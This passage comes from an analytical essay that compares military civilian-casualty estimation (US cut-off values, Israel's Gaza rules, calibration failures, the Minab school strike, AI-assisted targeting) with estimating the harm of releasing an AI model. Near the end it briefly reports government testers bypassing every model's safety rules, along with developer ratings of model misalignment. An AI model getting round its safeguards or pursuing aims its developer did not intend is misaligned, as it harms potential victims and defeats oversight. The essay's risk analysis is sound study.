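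A year later, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cited more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and widened the categories of target.

None of these reports gives a casualty number. The administration changed who approves strikes, which it could do without saying how much harm it considers acceptable. The effect on civilians depends on whether officers in the field approve strikes that officials in Washington would have refused or sent back for changes.

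### Israeli rules in Gaza

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, is the most detailed public account of a force changing its limits in wartime. Kingsley and several colleagues read dozens of military records and spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet targets, approve strikes or carry them out.

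The Israeli military had four levels of risk. Level Zero forbade putting any civilians at risk, and the other three allowed up to five, 10 and 20 civilian deaths per strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians, and the limit rarely reached 10 or more, although the actual death toll was sometimes much higher.

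At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel began, Israel's military leadership issued an order that made the highest level the standard. Mid-ranking officers could approve a strike that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The order also widened the range of targets to include the lowest-ranking fighters, whom the military could attack at home among relatives and neighbours. Officers needed permission from senior commanders only when a target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and the commanders regularly gave it.

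A second order, issued late on 8 October, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The leadership removed this limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would put more than 100 civilians at risk. Four officers involved in selecting targets said that such strikes needed the approval of senior generals or, in some cases, political leaders.

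The military later tightened some of the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that would endanger that many civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer, a limit far higher than before the war.

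The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented", citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters' efforts to hide among civilians and the extensive tunnel network. It said these factors affected which targets it chose and which precautions were feasible. A senior officer told the reporters that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

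The new limits do not determine whether any particular strike was lawful. The military's reply is relevant, since a greater threat can make a target more valuable. But the limit of 20 applied to small ammunition stocks and low-ranking fighters as well as to important targets, and the scale of the threat does not show that every target was worth the same risk to civilians.

A cut-off means little without the rank of the person who may approve strikes below it and the kind of target it covers. In Iraq in 2003, the commanders of the whole air war could approve strikes up to the American limit of 30. In Gaza, mid-ranking officers could approve strikes up to Israel's limit of 20, and against far less important targets. Israel's lower limit was therefore not necessarily stricter.

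### Fixed numbers and sliding scales

A fixed value is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it takes no account of what the attack would achieve, which is half of the proportionality rule. With a value of 10, a local commander decides on a strike that would kill nine people to destroy a few rifles, while a higher commander decides on one that would kill 11 to destroy a major headquarters.

A sliding scale corrects this by allowing more harm for a more valuable target. But it also gives officers a reason to overstate a target's importance, because a higher category brings more freedom to strike. The leadership can then loosen the rules not only by raising the numbers but also by moving a type of target into a higher category.

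In Gaza, the military kept its four levels but made the highest one standard. For strikes expected to kill fewer than 20 civilians, the rules then no longer distinguished between a lookout and a senior commander. The November order partly restored the distinction by lowering the limit for low-ranking fighters.

### Limits per strike and limits per day

A limit on the expected civilian casualties from each strike does not limit the total. Suppose officers may approve strikes with estimates of up to 20, and in one day they approve 40 strikes with an estimate of 15 each. The expected total is 600 casualties, but nobody more senior has had to consider any of the strikes or the total.

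With a daily limit of 500, the first 33 strikes would use up 495, and someone would have to make an exception for the next. The limit would partly fix the problem described earlier, that nobody has to judge the total harm of a campaign.

The American cut-off value in the 2015 instruction applied to each target separately. Casualties from all operations against the same target counted towards one estimate, so a second strike on a building did not start a new count. If the building next door was also a target, it had its own estimate.

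Cumulative limits have faults too. A daily limit resets at midnight, so 500 a day would allow 30,000 over 60 days. The order of proposals also affects which strikes are refused, so the strike that exceeds the limit may be more valuable, and endanger fewer people, than those approved that morning. A force could avoid this by reviewing the whole campaign when the total reaches the limit, and by having officers consider the pending strikes together instead of refusing whichever comes last.

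### Changing the number

In both countries, the people who set the limits could also change them quickly and without public debate. The Israeli leadership raised the limit per strike within hours of the attack, then introduced a daily limit and withdrew it within two days. The first tightening the Times reporters describe came four weeks after the loosening. The Pentagon removed cut-off values in 2018, but the change attracted little attention until the press reported it.

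Changing limits quickly has advantages in war. A limit suited to patrols in a quiet province may be wrong for a battle in a city, and the short-lived permissions in Ramadi let commanders loosen the rules for one block without loosening them everywhere. But fear and anger are also strongest in an emergency. A dozen officers told the Times that some of those involved in the counteroffensive had become less strict about military protocol after the shock of 7 October.

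A cut-off therefore constrains subordinates much more than it constrains their leaders. If leaders can raise it by an order that nobody outside the chain of command sees, it cannot protect civilians when those leaders decide to accept more harm. An expiry date on each increase would at least require them to renew it deliberately. The rules could also require someone other than the person requesting an increase to agree to it.

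### Quota or review

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US military academy at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might take the daily limit of 500 as a quota they had to reach. Israeli military officials said the limit was a precaution to cap the number of strikes each day. The reporters described no case of officers trying to reach 500, and the limit was in force for only two days.

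There is more support for a milder charge, that officers treat the number as an allowance and stop asking whether the harm is worthwhile once an estimate falls below it. Gersten's account of how the cut-off began describes this use. The American label "low" encouraged it, since with a cut-off of 30 the label would have applied to a strike expected to injure or kill 30 people.

An allowance for each strike also becomes more dangerous when superiors want more strikes. Five Israeli officers said that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. Each extra target brought its own allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths.

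Woods told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower cut-off values led to better outcomes for civilians. The relationship is plausible but hard to prove, because leaders tend to raise the limit when fighting intensifies. In Gaza, Israeli leaders also expanded the list of targets and largely stopped firing warning shots at roofs, so the rise in deaths cannot be attributed to the limit alone.

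Records of the estimates would help show whether officers treated the cut-off value as an allowance, since many estimates would then probably fall just below it. The same pattern would appear if staff had redesigned strikes to get under the value, which a cut-off should encourage, or if they had understated the expected harm. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to check earlier drafts of each plan and compare the final estimate with the actual harm.

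The best evidence that cut-offs force a review comes from the planned strikes of 2003, when staff discarded or changed many aim points before the most dangerous targets reached the President. This filtering may also explain why Rumsfeld approved every strike sent to him. If commanders drop weak proposals because they expect scrutiny, the ones that reach the top will be strong. But an official who approved everything regardless of merit would have the same record, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully he reviewed the strikes.

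Gersten's experience in the campaign against Islamic State is harder to reconcile with a real review. When he needed a value of 14 or 15, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, at night. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. These were urgent strikes, and he said that when there was time for a discussion, it could take hours.

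## How well military estimates and judgements have held up

Referring dangerous strikes to a more senior officer protects civilians only if the casualty estimates are accurate enough to trigger the referral and the officer can recognise excessive harm. There is little evidence that American estimates are accurate, and trained people disagree about how much harm is excessive. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut most of the staff at the centre it set up to learn from strikes that harmed civilians.

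### Calibration

Calibrating a method means comparing its predictions with what happened and correcting it where they differ. If analysts predicted three casualties for each of 100 strikes, 300 in all, and investigators later found 900, the estimates would be too low by a factor of three, and the analysts could adjust their tables.

A Joint Staff study called for this kind of check in 2010. A 2018 follow-up, co-authored by Larry Lewis, who had worked on the first study, found that nobody had ever calibrated the process against real outcomes. The follow-up, quoted in Defense Daily, noted that the process could overestimate casualties as well as underestimate them. If it overestimated them in some situations, correcting it would give commanders more freedom to strike.

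In January 2021 the work had still not been done. Lewis told Defense Daily that nobody in the department was championing it and that it had no dedicated funding. The Pentagon had also released nothing on how well its main estimation software worked, and it does not appear to have published a calibration since.

A proper test of military estimates of civilian harm would need to include strikes with no reported harm as well as those that led to complaints, with a reliable count of the people hurt in each. Investigators who looked only at complaints would find many estimates that were too low and hardly any that were too high.

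Even a well-calibrated formula would have covered only part of the campaign against Islamic State. In most of the campaign's strikes, crews and controllers identified and attacked the target within minutes or hours, and they often judged the danger to civilians from a video feed under time pressure.

On 17 March 2017, American forces bombed a building in West Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Staff did not make even an informal estimate of civilian harm, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused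 approval if he had known.

Running the standard calculation might have prompted someone to ask who was in the building, but it would not have accounted for the secondary explosion. Lewis saw a wider pattern of strikes on buildings causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

### Misidentified targets

The casualty formula counts civilians near a target but does not account for the chance that the target has been misidentified. If a crew mistakes a family's car for a car bomb and strikes it, the estimate may be right for people on the pavement but will leave out the family killed in the car. The 2015 instruction attributes most incidents of collateral damage to this kind of mistake, so better population density tables would not prevent them.

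The fullest public evidence comes from Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for The New York Times, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military reviews of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these cases "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

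In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a village in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where villagers were sheltering for the night, killing more than 120 people. In Ramadi in 2015, forces struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The object was a child, and according to the monitoring group Airwars (2023), reviewers recognised a small person when they watched the footage on a 62-inch television.

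More time to observe did not always prevent mistakes. In December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours before a strike that killed at least seven civilians. They had wrongly believed these civilians were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. Khan found repeated signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. For example, observers mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters.

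Khan also reports that in more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died after entering the target area when the weapon was already on its way. That is hard to reconcile with the instruction's claim that most incidents come from misidentification, unless many cases involved both, though the two sources also cover different periods. The formula leaves out both deaths from misidentification and deaths of passers-by who appear unexpectedly.

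The reviews were poorly suited to finding such errors. The command that approved a strike often reviewed it too, and reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing. A Central Command spokesman replied that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. That is consistent with the law, which judges an attack on what the attacker could have foreseen, but it does not explain why the military did so little to find the causes.

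For a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University, Lewis looked for patterns across the reviews. Almost all of his findings were missing from the final report. He told the Times that the military had used its more precise weapons to make attacks it might not have made before, such as strikes in city streets, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians.

### The sample of 103 strikes

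Stephen Renner, who chaired the strategy department at the US Air War College, objected in *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"* that the Times had left out the scale of the campaign. He wrote that Khan's team had visited the sites of 103 air strikes and found some evidence of civilian casualties at a fifth of them. He compared this with the more than 118,000 munitions coalition aircraft used through 2019.

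That comparison does not lower the one-in-five rate. If the 103 sites were a random sample, about 20 percent of all strikes harmed civilians, give or take eight percentage points, and a larger campaign would mean more victims. Munitions are also the wrong unit, because a single strike can use several. Renner's total is more useful for comparison with the 216 credible cases. They look few against 118,000 munitions, but they came from fewer than half of the military's reviews and include only harm that the military accepted.

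A better objection is that the sample may not be representative. Researchers can visit a bombed street more easily than a remote desert position, and strikes on streets probably endanger more civilians. The one-in-five figure probably comes from a field survey earlier than the visits Khan reported in 2021. It cannot describe those visits, because the military accepted that civilians had been hurt at 60 of the sites.

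Renner also argued that the strikes had to be seen in context. Islamic State killed more than 23,000 civilians in Iraq between April 2014 and October 2016, by one count, and Iraqi forces requested most of the strikes there. These facts are relevant to whether the harm was excessive, but they do not show whether anyone had predicted it.

### Two counts of the dead

By June 2023 the coalition had acknowledged 1,437 civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State, while Airwars had counted at least 8,198, nearly six times as many. They used different evidence and rules for what to include.

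The coalition accepted a case only if it judged that one of its strikes had more likely than not caused the harm. It rejected many reports because it had no record of a strike at that time and place, or because the details were too vague. Reviewers also dismissed reports when video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to establish whether anyone had been harmed, and overhead video cannot show people under a collapsed roof. Groups outside the military rely more on local news, social media, witnesses and site visits, and don't have access to the coalition's strike logs or intelligence.

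Either count could be wrong. In a city under fire from several forces, residents may blame an aircraft for an artillery shell, which would inflate the total for air strikes. An incomplete strike log would make the official count too low. Khan's visits, some of them to sites of rejected cases, turned up hundreds of uncounted deaths, which suggests that the official figure is much too low but does not establish that 8,198 is right.

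The gap between the coalition's death toll and Airwars's also affects how well calibrated the estimates appear. If the estimates for a set of strikes added up to 1,500 deaths, they would look accurate against the coalition's total and far too low against Airwars's.

### Agreement on what is excessive

Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people with relevant training reach similar answers. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they questioned 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

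The academics and officers understood the principle. Their answers changed with the facts that ought to matter, unlike the public's. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing on how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could supply an exchange rate between military value and civilian lives, "but they couldn't".

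Israeli officers in the study accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers, and the academics' answers also differed between Americans and others. In October 2023, however, Israel's leadership let mid-ranking officers risk 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter. This does not contradict the study, because the officers surveyed may have been different people and they answered in calmer conditions. But it does show that a peacetime questionnaire is a poor guide to the limits an army will set in war.

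The results pose a problem for the legal standard of the reasonable military commander, which relies on such commanders agreeing in many cases. When they disagree, the protection civilians receive depends partly on which officer decides. Commanders may still agree in extreme cases, and two scenarios cannot show how often they disagree in other cases.

Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security, concluded that armies should concentrate on the procedure before an attack and the investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article about the experiment, proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which would shift attention from the right number to the character of the person deciding. Outsiders could more easily check whether an army follows Cohen's advice, since they can inspect records and procedures but not an officer's character.

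The disagreement also gives some support to cut-off values, because a preset number sends similar cases to the same level of command, whoever is on duty. The number may still be wrong, since the leaders who choose it know no better than anyone else how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

### Numbers as anchors

A preset number may also influence the judgement it is meant to prompt. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, even when later information should change the answer. An officer may come to see 12 deaths as modest under a cut-off of 30 but alarming under a cut-off of zero. Similarly, a commander who first hears a casualty estimate of two could adjust it too little when a new report suggests that a building is crowded.

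In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey extend the concern to software that ranks targets or predicts harm. They argue that such tools turn a judgement about a particular situation into numbers and thresholds, and that people are encouraged to defer to the tools because they look authoritative. A commander who receives a ranked list may also never learn which options the software left out.

The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on what is known about human judgement in general. Researchers could test it by giving officers identical scenarios with different cut-off values and comparing their answers. If the cut-off had a strong effect, commanders would have reason to write down their own judgement before seeing it. They would still need to see the estimate of expected harm to judge whether that harm is excessive.

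### The American programme and its reduction

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. A December 2023 instruction required a standard process for assessing reports of harm. Assessors must be objective and must not have been directly involved in the event, which addresses one of the weaknesses Khan found. Assessments must also identify causes and help the forces learn.

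The plan's main institution was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and advised commands. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The department also stopped work on a platform for managing data on civilian harm, which matters because calibration depends on comparable records from many strikes.

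The centre continued some of its work. It trained 212 people during the year, ran a course on assessing civilian harm that covered misidentified targets, and wrote a classified study of lessons from the 2025 air campaign in Yemen. But Wes Bryant, its chief of civilian harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told Nick Turse that the centre had little or no influence on operations. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) quotes Bryant's view that the department kept part of the centre mainly so that it could claim to be following the law.

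Bryant lost his job in the cuts and has reason to be critical, but the law seems to explain what survived. Congress requires the department to report on the centre and to count civilian casualties every year, and both reports for 2025 appeared. Those requirements did not protect the centre's staff, data or influence.

### The count for 2025

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to American operations in 2025. For 2024 the Pentagon had counted two deaths and two injuries, according to Al-Monitor (2026). All the casualties in the 2025 total came from three air strikes in Yemen in April.

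| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Near Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

The report's text reverses the Saada figures, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total is 132 deaths, not 153. The inconsistency suggests that nobody checked this report for Congress very carefully.

The total is also incomplete. On 1 February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and three reports from Somalia were still open. For the three strikes in the table, investigators used intelligence, images and public reports but did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 civilians killed in the campaign, according to *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres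 in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com.

Some deaths are missing from the count because of how the department classified the victims or the operation. CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the count includes nobody killed in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The command responsible for Latin America reported no civilian casualties, and the department does not count anyone it decides has lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities.

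The report gives no casualty estimate from before any of the three strikes, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone approved a strike expected to kill about 80 people at Ras Isa, or whether planners expected far fewer deaths. The first would raise the question of whether the harm was excessive, while the second would suggest that the estimate, or the intelligence behind it, was wrong. Central Command said at the time that it was cutting off fuel and revenue to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

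The missing estimates also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *US military claims legal compliance amid unlawful killings* (2026) calls for the Ras Isa strike and the Saada strike, which hit a migrant detention centre, to be investigated as possible war crimes. Investigators would need to know how much civilian harm the planners had predicted.

The same report corrects older records, adding eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from a strike in Somalia that April. After civil society groups supplied new information about the Somali case, Africa Command reviewed the footage again and interviewed more people. The process can still correct mistakes, but corrections made eight years later come too late to inform the strikes that soon follow.

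### The Minab school strike

In February 2026, in the opening days of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Turse, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Associated Press (2026) puts the toll at up to 168. In a statement on the Pentagon's casualty report, Senator Jack Reed cited credible reports of at least 175 deaths.

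Schools belong on the American no-strike list, so the error, if it was one, probably came before or after the casualty calculation. The building may have been missing from the list or mistaken for something else, or the missile may have missed its intended target. The public death tolls don't show which explanation is correct, and each would require a different remedy.

Defence officials told Turse that the protection centre's remaining staff could not investigate strikes like this one. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that the 13,629 munitions used had led to one active civilian casualty investigation. The Intercept (2026) reported that his command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. An official expected a backlog lasting several years because that person had not yet finished the cases from Yemen.

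Cutting the staff who check for civilian harm can make a war look less harmful than it was, because cases that have not been examined do not enter the official count. A command with one specialist cannot examine many reports quickly, so one active investigation does not mean that only one strike harmed civilians. Airwars recorded nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, though American attacks may not have caused all of them.

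Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the backlash could lead the department to reverse part of the reduction (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). New staff could resume assessments fairly soon, but evidence from earlier strikes becomes harder to recover as witnesses move away and rubble is cleared.

### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

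The Department of War confirms that the Army and other forces have rapidly adopted the Maven Smart System, AI software that helps commanders follow a battle. The protection centre added a layer that shows information about civilians. During an exercise, it also tested an AI assistant that cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent. The Department of War does not report whether the assistant's answers were as accurate as the staff's.

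How the armed forces used AI in Iran is less certain. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the United States credits AI tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They also write that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, helped identify targets and decide which to attack first. These claims come from a critical commentary, and the underlying records are not public.

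The figures are hard to reconcile. Cooper's total of 13,629 munitions is barely one for each of 13,000 targets, so the two numbers may measure different things. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days works out to about 340 a day, a third of the reported rate of target generation. People may have rejected the other targets, or the forces may have lacked the aircraft and weapons to strike them.

A high number of targets per day does not alone show that people stopped checking them. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide that many people, but 15 minutes is very little time to discover that a building is a school. To judge the checks, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each and how often they rejected one.

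The public evidence does not establish whether AI played any part in the Minab strike, or whether AI-supported targeting has reduced or increased civilian casualties overall. More precise intelligence could reduce casualties per strike, but a faster supply of targets could lead to so many more strikes that the total rises. Separating the two effects would require comparing the harm staff predicted for each strike with the harm that followed, which Lewis called for in a 2018 study.

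## Estimating the harm an AI release may do to outsiders

Before a strike, military staff estimate casualties by multiplying an area by a population density and a casualty factor. To produce a comparable number for an AI release, a developer would have to predict how many people will use the model to cause harm, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most developers instead test what a model can do and choose safeguards based on the results.

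### The risk chain

A developer could begin with one pathway to harm, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The expected harm in a year is:

**expected harm = people who attempt the attack × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success**

The developer would calculate this for a world with the release and for one without it. The difference is the release's marginal risk on that pathway, and adding the marginal risks of all pathways gives the release's total marginal risk.

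If the release changes only the chance of success, the marginal risk is people × attempts × added chance of success × damage. But a capable model could also draw in people who used to lack the skill, let each attacker make more attempts, or help attackers find richer victims. These effects multiply, so a model that raised each of the four factors by half would make the expected harm about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

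Multiplying four averages also assumes that the factors are unrelated. If the attackers with the best chance of success also choose the richest victims, the true figure is higher than the estimate. Overlapping pathways can make the estimate too high. If one pathway covers thieves who sell stolen passwords and another covers the ransomware gangs who buy them, an analyst could count the same damage twice.

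The people in this formula are the attackers, rather than the potential victims as in the military formula. Victims appear only in the last factor, the damage, which a developer would have to express in deaths and injuries to get something like a casualty estimate. Murray and colleagues express it in dollars, although they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill.

Harm from accidents, and from systems that act against their instructions, needs a different calculation. It would multiply the number of tasks people give the system by the chance of a harmful action in each task, the chance that nobody stops that action, and the damage it would do.

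### Evidence for each link

Capability tests mostly help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. A tester gives the model a set of hacking problems, for example, and counts how many it solves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs such tests and reports having studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. But test scores don't measure how many people want to attack a hospital. Good tests are also scarce for some skills. Murray and colleagues considered 24 sets of cyber tests and used two, partly because many of the others were multiple-choice. They found no suitable test for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access.

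A controlled trial measures the added chance of success more directly. Researchers give the model to one group but not another, and compare how many in each group complete the task. Such trials are expensive and can test only existing models, and researchers cannot recruit a foreign intelligence service to take part.

Records of past incidents can show how many attackers there are, how often they strike and what the damage costs. But the records have large gaps, because attackers publish little and mostly describe their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The figures also go out of date as attackers change their methods. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to lock its victims' files as well as steal them, but now it increasingly just steals them.

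When records and trials don't provide enough data, analysts ask experts for numerical estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of this method to estimate the risks of power plants. The paper acknowledges that some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, have no precedent, so experts have little evidence on which to base their estimates. It predicts that tests and trials will eventually replace some of these expert estimates.

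### Nine models of cyber misuse

Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from a lone amateur with $1,000 to a leading state. They estimated the expected annual losses without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in their two sets of tests.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected losses with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | One amateur | Higher, with the largest increase |
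| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Phishing for passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Overloading an online service | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small power utility | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
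| Sabotage of a large power utility | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
| Espionage | Most capable states | Lower |

The team used incident reports, case studies and security companies' figures for the estimates without AI, and an outside expert reviewed each model. The team divided each attack into as many as 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and assumed that the attacker had to complete every one. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step, given success at the step before.

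With this structure, a modest error repeated at every step can triple the result. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team linked each factor to one of two sets of tests, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. For each task, they asked experts how large a given factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

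The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. The team used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm, because it alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

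Finally, a computer simulation picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible losses that reflected both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements among experts, whereas the American casualty worksheet doesn't produce a range.

The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical stronger AI raised them further. No single factor explained most of the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly helped attacks succeed, and in others it mainly increased the number of attacks or the damage they caused. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI.

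The two decreases deserve little weight. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges without AI, and that alone lowers the average when the original range has a long upper tail.

The ransomware scenario, which used both human and AI experts, shows how much the estimate of harm depends on who supplies the numbers. The AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70 percent lower. If all three were 70 percent too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The actual increase in total losses estimated from the human experts' answers was at times more than ten times the increase estimated from the AI's.

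The humans were not obviously reliable either. One person's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A few extreme results pulled the average loss in their combined estimate above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which would be more informative here than an average.

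They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer considering a release would also have to make at least three changes:

- **The comparison.** The study compares a world where attackers use AI fully with one where they get no useful help from it. A release adds to a world that already contains other models, so its marginal risk is usually smaller.
- **The developer's safeguards.** The study assumes that attackers get unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. A developer could multiply by the chance that they actually do.
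- **Defence.** The study includes no improvement in the victims' defences, though defenders can use AI too.

All three would tend to lower the estimate. On the other hand, the study leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, and its nine scenarios do not cover all cybercrime.

The chance of getting past the safeguards changes with each generation of models. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* describes testers taking several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier model. That is progress, but the Institute could still bypass every system it had tested. A longer search also does not reduce the harm in proportion, because one successful tester can publish the method.

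### Why developers use capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The researchers thought risk thresholds were better in principle, because harm is what people care about, but considered the available risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on.

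They proposed using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first decide how much risk it could accept, then model the pathways to harm to find which abilities would push the risk above that level. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability tests, and the risk estimate would be one consideration among several.

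The paper also gives reasons for stating a risk threshold even when the estimates are poor. A company that commits to a limit in advance has less room to decide that a model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready and profitable. The limit also gives staff an incentive to produce estimates that fall below it. Capability thresholds do not remove that incentive, because a company also chooses which tests to run and how hard to try to get a dangerous answer out of the model.

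Capability thresholds resemble the first four levels of the American method for strikes, at which analysts measure distances instead of counting people. Both replace an estimate of harm with something easier to measure. Engineers can calculate how likely a fragment is to wound someone at a given distance, but nobody has measured how many extra crimes result from releasing a model with a given test score. Murray and colleagues object that without an estimate of risk, a developer cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

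By 2026 at least one developer had begun to rate risk as well as capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from "known misalignment" is "low" and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

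These ratings combine probability and harm, as a risk threshold does, but in words. One reader might take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in 100, while another might take it to mean one in 100,000. Nobody can compare such a rating with a numerical limit, or check later whether it was too optimistic. Capability tests have limits too. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated", because the models did so well that the tests could no longer show whether a danger had grown.

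### How a release differs from a strike

Even with an agreed formula, the inputs for a release would be much less certain than those for a strike.

| | Strike | AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A weapon with tested effects | Users who change their methods when one fails |
| Area | A hazard area on a map | Anywhere people can use the model or suffer from its use |
| People exposed | A local population that staff can count or estimate | Potentially anyone |
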